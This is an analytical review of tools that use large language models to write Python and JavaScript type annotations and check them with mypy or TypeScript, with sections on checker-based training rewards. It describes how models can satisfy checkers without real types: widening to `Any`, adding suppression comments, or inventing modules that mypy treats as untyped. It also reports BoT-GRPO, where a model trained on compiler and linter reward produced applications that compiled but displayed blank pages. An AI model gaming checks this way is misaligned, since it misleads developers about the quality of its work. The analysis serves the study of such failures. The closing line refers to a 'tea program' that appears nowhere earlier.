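*Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, by Bharti, Jha and colleagues, tests the loop on whole snippets of code. The model first receives a snippet and its syntax tree, and returns the snippet with annotations. If mypy reports errors, the model receives a second prompt with the annotated code and the exact error messages. The loop allows up to ten rounds. Both prompts include instructions to use precise types, produce code that mypy can validate, and make reasonable assumptions where a type is ambiguous, but neither mentions `Any`.

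The test used 6,000 snippets from ManyTypes4Py:

| Model | Snippets that pass mypy | Exact match | Base match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 88.6% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| o3-mini | about 88.6% | 70.2% | 79.1% |
| o4-mini | about 88.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

The three stronger models pass the checker 23 points more often than GPT-4o-mini, but their exact match with the programmers' annotations is only 3 to 5.5 points higher, so much of the difference in passing must come from something else.

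The match scores cover passing and failing snippets together, so they don't separately measure the quality of the annotations that mypy accepted. If every snippet had the same number of annotations, GPT-4.1-mini's exact match on passing snippets could be from 67% (if everything in the failing snippets matched) to 80% (if nothing did). The range for GPT-4o-mini would be 47% to 99%.

Most of the snippets that eventually passed mypy did so on the first attempt, before any repair (86.4% for GPT-4o-mini and over 91% for each of the other models). Repairs added about 9 points to GPT-4o-mini's pass rate and at most 8 to the others'. If the repair loop did push the models towards `Any`, it probably affected the final output for only a few hundred snippets per model.

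GPT-4o-mini needed an average of 0.78 repairs per passing snippet, but 86.4% of those snippets needed none, so the rest must have needed between five and six each. The same calculation gives about six for the other models. One would expect fewer repairs if the models had switched to `Any` at the first error, although some errors have no annotation to widen.

Bharti and colleagues don't report how often the models used `Any`. They say the models sometimes defaulted to overly broad types in unfamiliar code, and they give one example, a function that takes `Any` and returns `Dict[Any, Any]`. They don't say whether the model wrote this on its first attempt or after an error. They suggest scanning the output for `Any` and sending it back to the model with a special repair prompt. That might work where a more specific type would also pass the checker. Where only `Any` passes, the scan would reject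 `Any` and the checker would reject its replacement, over and over, until the loop ran out of rounds.

### Why three models might share a pass rate

The paper does not explain why three models all pass about 88.6% of the snippets. The remaining snippets, roughly 684, may be largely the same for each model and contain errors that annotations cannot fix. Bharti and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the failures to faults in the code, such as invalid syntax, undefined names and relative imports that fail outside the project.

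Their list also includes missing return statements, which are a less clear case:

```python
def first_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int | None:
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            return n
```

The annotation is correct, because a Python function that reaches its end returns `None`. Mypy still reports a missing return statement. It doesn't report this error when the declared return type is `None` or `Any`, so changing the type to `Any` clears it. Adding `return None` at the end would be a better repair, but an annotation tool is not supposed to edit the code. A model that follows this rule can therefore satisfy mypy here only by making a correct annotation worse.

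### What mypy checks when imports are missing

Each snippet in the test came from a larger project, but mypy checked it alone in a temporary file, without the classes and functions from the project's other files. By default, mypy would have reported an error for nearly every import from the project, however good the annotations were. Bharti and colleagues avoided these errors with two mypy flags.

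The first, `--ignore-missing-imports`, stops mypy from reporting modules that it cannot find. Everything the snippet imports from such a module gets the type `Any`. For example, suppose the file `billing.py` is missing:

```python
from billing import Invoice

def due(invoice: Invoice) -> int:
    return invoice.totl
```

Mypy treats the annotation `Invoice` as `Any`, even though it looks specific and may match the programmer's exactly. Mypy accepts the misspelt attribute and would also accept a call that passes a number as the invoice. It would report no error even if `billing` had no class called `Invoice`. A model could therefore invent both a module and a class, and the result would pass as easily as `Any`, but a scan for `Any` would not find it.

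The second flag, `--follow-imports=silent`, applies to modules that mypy can find. Mypy still reads them and uses their types, but it reports errors only in the file under test. If a wrong annotation in the snippet caused an error in an imported module, mypy would not report that error to the loop.

The flags are a reasonable way to handle missing files, since without them the checker would reject correct annotations. But they make the loop's feedback weakest for types that the project defines, which are also the hardest to predict. Running the loop on whole repositories would avoid most of this problem, though the check would be slower.

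### Resolved errors and untyped code in AgenticTyper

A model can also end the loop by changing the program. The pipeline with mypy does not compare the code before and after annotation, but AgenticTyper, Pohle's tool for JavaScript projects, does. Its agents write types in comments that the TypeScript compiler reads and JavaScript ignores. After every edit, the tool converts the file to plain JavaScript, compares it with the original and alerts the agent if the program would behave differently.

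Requiring that the program's behaviour stay unchanged rules out one kind of false repair but not `any`, since a comment that declares a parameter as `any` has no effect on behaviour. The agents inserted 409 suppression comments for 633 initial errors. The smaller project, with 6,000 lines, had 56 comments for 63 errors, and the larger, with 75,000 lines, had 353 for 570. These ratios are only a rough guide to how many errors the agents fixed with types, because one comment can cover several errors on a line and a new annotation can expose errors that were not in the initial count. Still, the agents must often have "resolved" errors by marking them for later.

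Pohle judged all but 26 of the comments necessary. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had suppressed errors at several places where the code used a value instead of adding one suppression at the errors' common source. The necessary comments covered bugs and working code that TypeScript rejects, such as code that relies on automatic conversion between types.

For a maintainer, a suppression comment is often better than `any`, which can spread to every value computed from it and which the compiler never flags for removal. The comment affects one line, and the compiler reports it as unnecessary once the error is gone.

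Even without suppressions, resolving all 633 errors would not have made the projects typed, because `noImplicitAny` was still off and a function without annotations could pass without an error. Pohle plans to turn that option on in a second phase and strict checking on in a third, but only the first phase existed at publication. In the later phases, Pohle also plans to measure type coverage (the percentage of program elements that have types), review the annotations manually, and record the hours needed to clean them up. The coverage figure will be informative only if it counts an explicit `any` as untyped. Otherwise an agent could satisfy both the compiler and the coverage measure by declaring every unannotated parameter as `any`.

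A full count would also include assertions, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a certain type or as never null. Lee and colleagues found that coding agents' pull requests used both assertions and `any` more often than people's did. Their data doesn't show whether the agents added them in response to compiler errors.

### Giving the model evidence instead of errors

An error message shows that two types conflict, but often not which one is wrong. SALT, the tool in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, gives the model evidence about the types before it answers. Its static analysis traces values from callers into functions, and requirements from functions back to callers. When this determines a type, SALT writes the annotation without calling the model. Otherwise, it includes the findings in the prompt, such as that one caller passes a list of strings for a parameter and another passes a value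 of unknown type.

SALT also works in a loop, repeating the analysis after each batch of answers, but it stops when every function has its annotations, whether or not a checker would accept them. It first chooses the functions whose types would determine the most others. In one example, a single question to the model is enough to annotate all five functions.

Across three models, SALT was 3.5% more accurate than the coding assistant Aider on average and made 35.7% fewer calls to the model. SALT also wrote fewer standalone `Any` annotations than Aider. This may be because its prompts include evidence or because it takes many annotations directly from its analysis, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

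### Training on the checker's verdict

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a type annotator using a checker's output as the reward, so it is unknown whether such training would increase the use of `any`. Researchers have used similar rewards to train models to write code, with mixed results.

In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a model learned to write web applications. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code), about 74% of the applications compiled, but they displayed a blank page. In one example, the model wrote a heading and two input fields for a crop planner, followed by a string of meaningless words.

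Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Beyond Execution* with Pylint, a Python linter that grades code on many kinds of defect. They trained DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. With Pylint's score as the reward, it solved 67.1% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval, compared with 53.9% when the reward came from running tests and 52.0% when the code only had to parse. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, Pylint's advantage over the test reward was only 0.6 points. Ouyang and colleagues measured success with tests, so a model that had learned only to raise its Pylint score would have done badly.

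*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a reward that could apply to annotation more directly. It assigns each state of the code a value

Φ = −w_D D + w_S S + w_A A

where D is the number of errors and warnings, S measures safety, A measures confidence that the tool has selected the right piece of code, and the weights w are not negative. The model earns a reward when Φ rises. If a change removes one error and leaves S and A alone, Φ rises by w_D, whether the change was to `float` or to `Any`.

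The proposal uses this reward to supplement a separate reward for completing the task, which could in principle distinguish the two changes. For most programming tasks, that separate reward comes from running tests. Tests would not help with annotations, because Python normally ignores them when a program runs, and the tea program prints the same line with either annotation.
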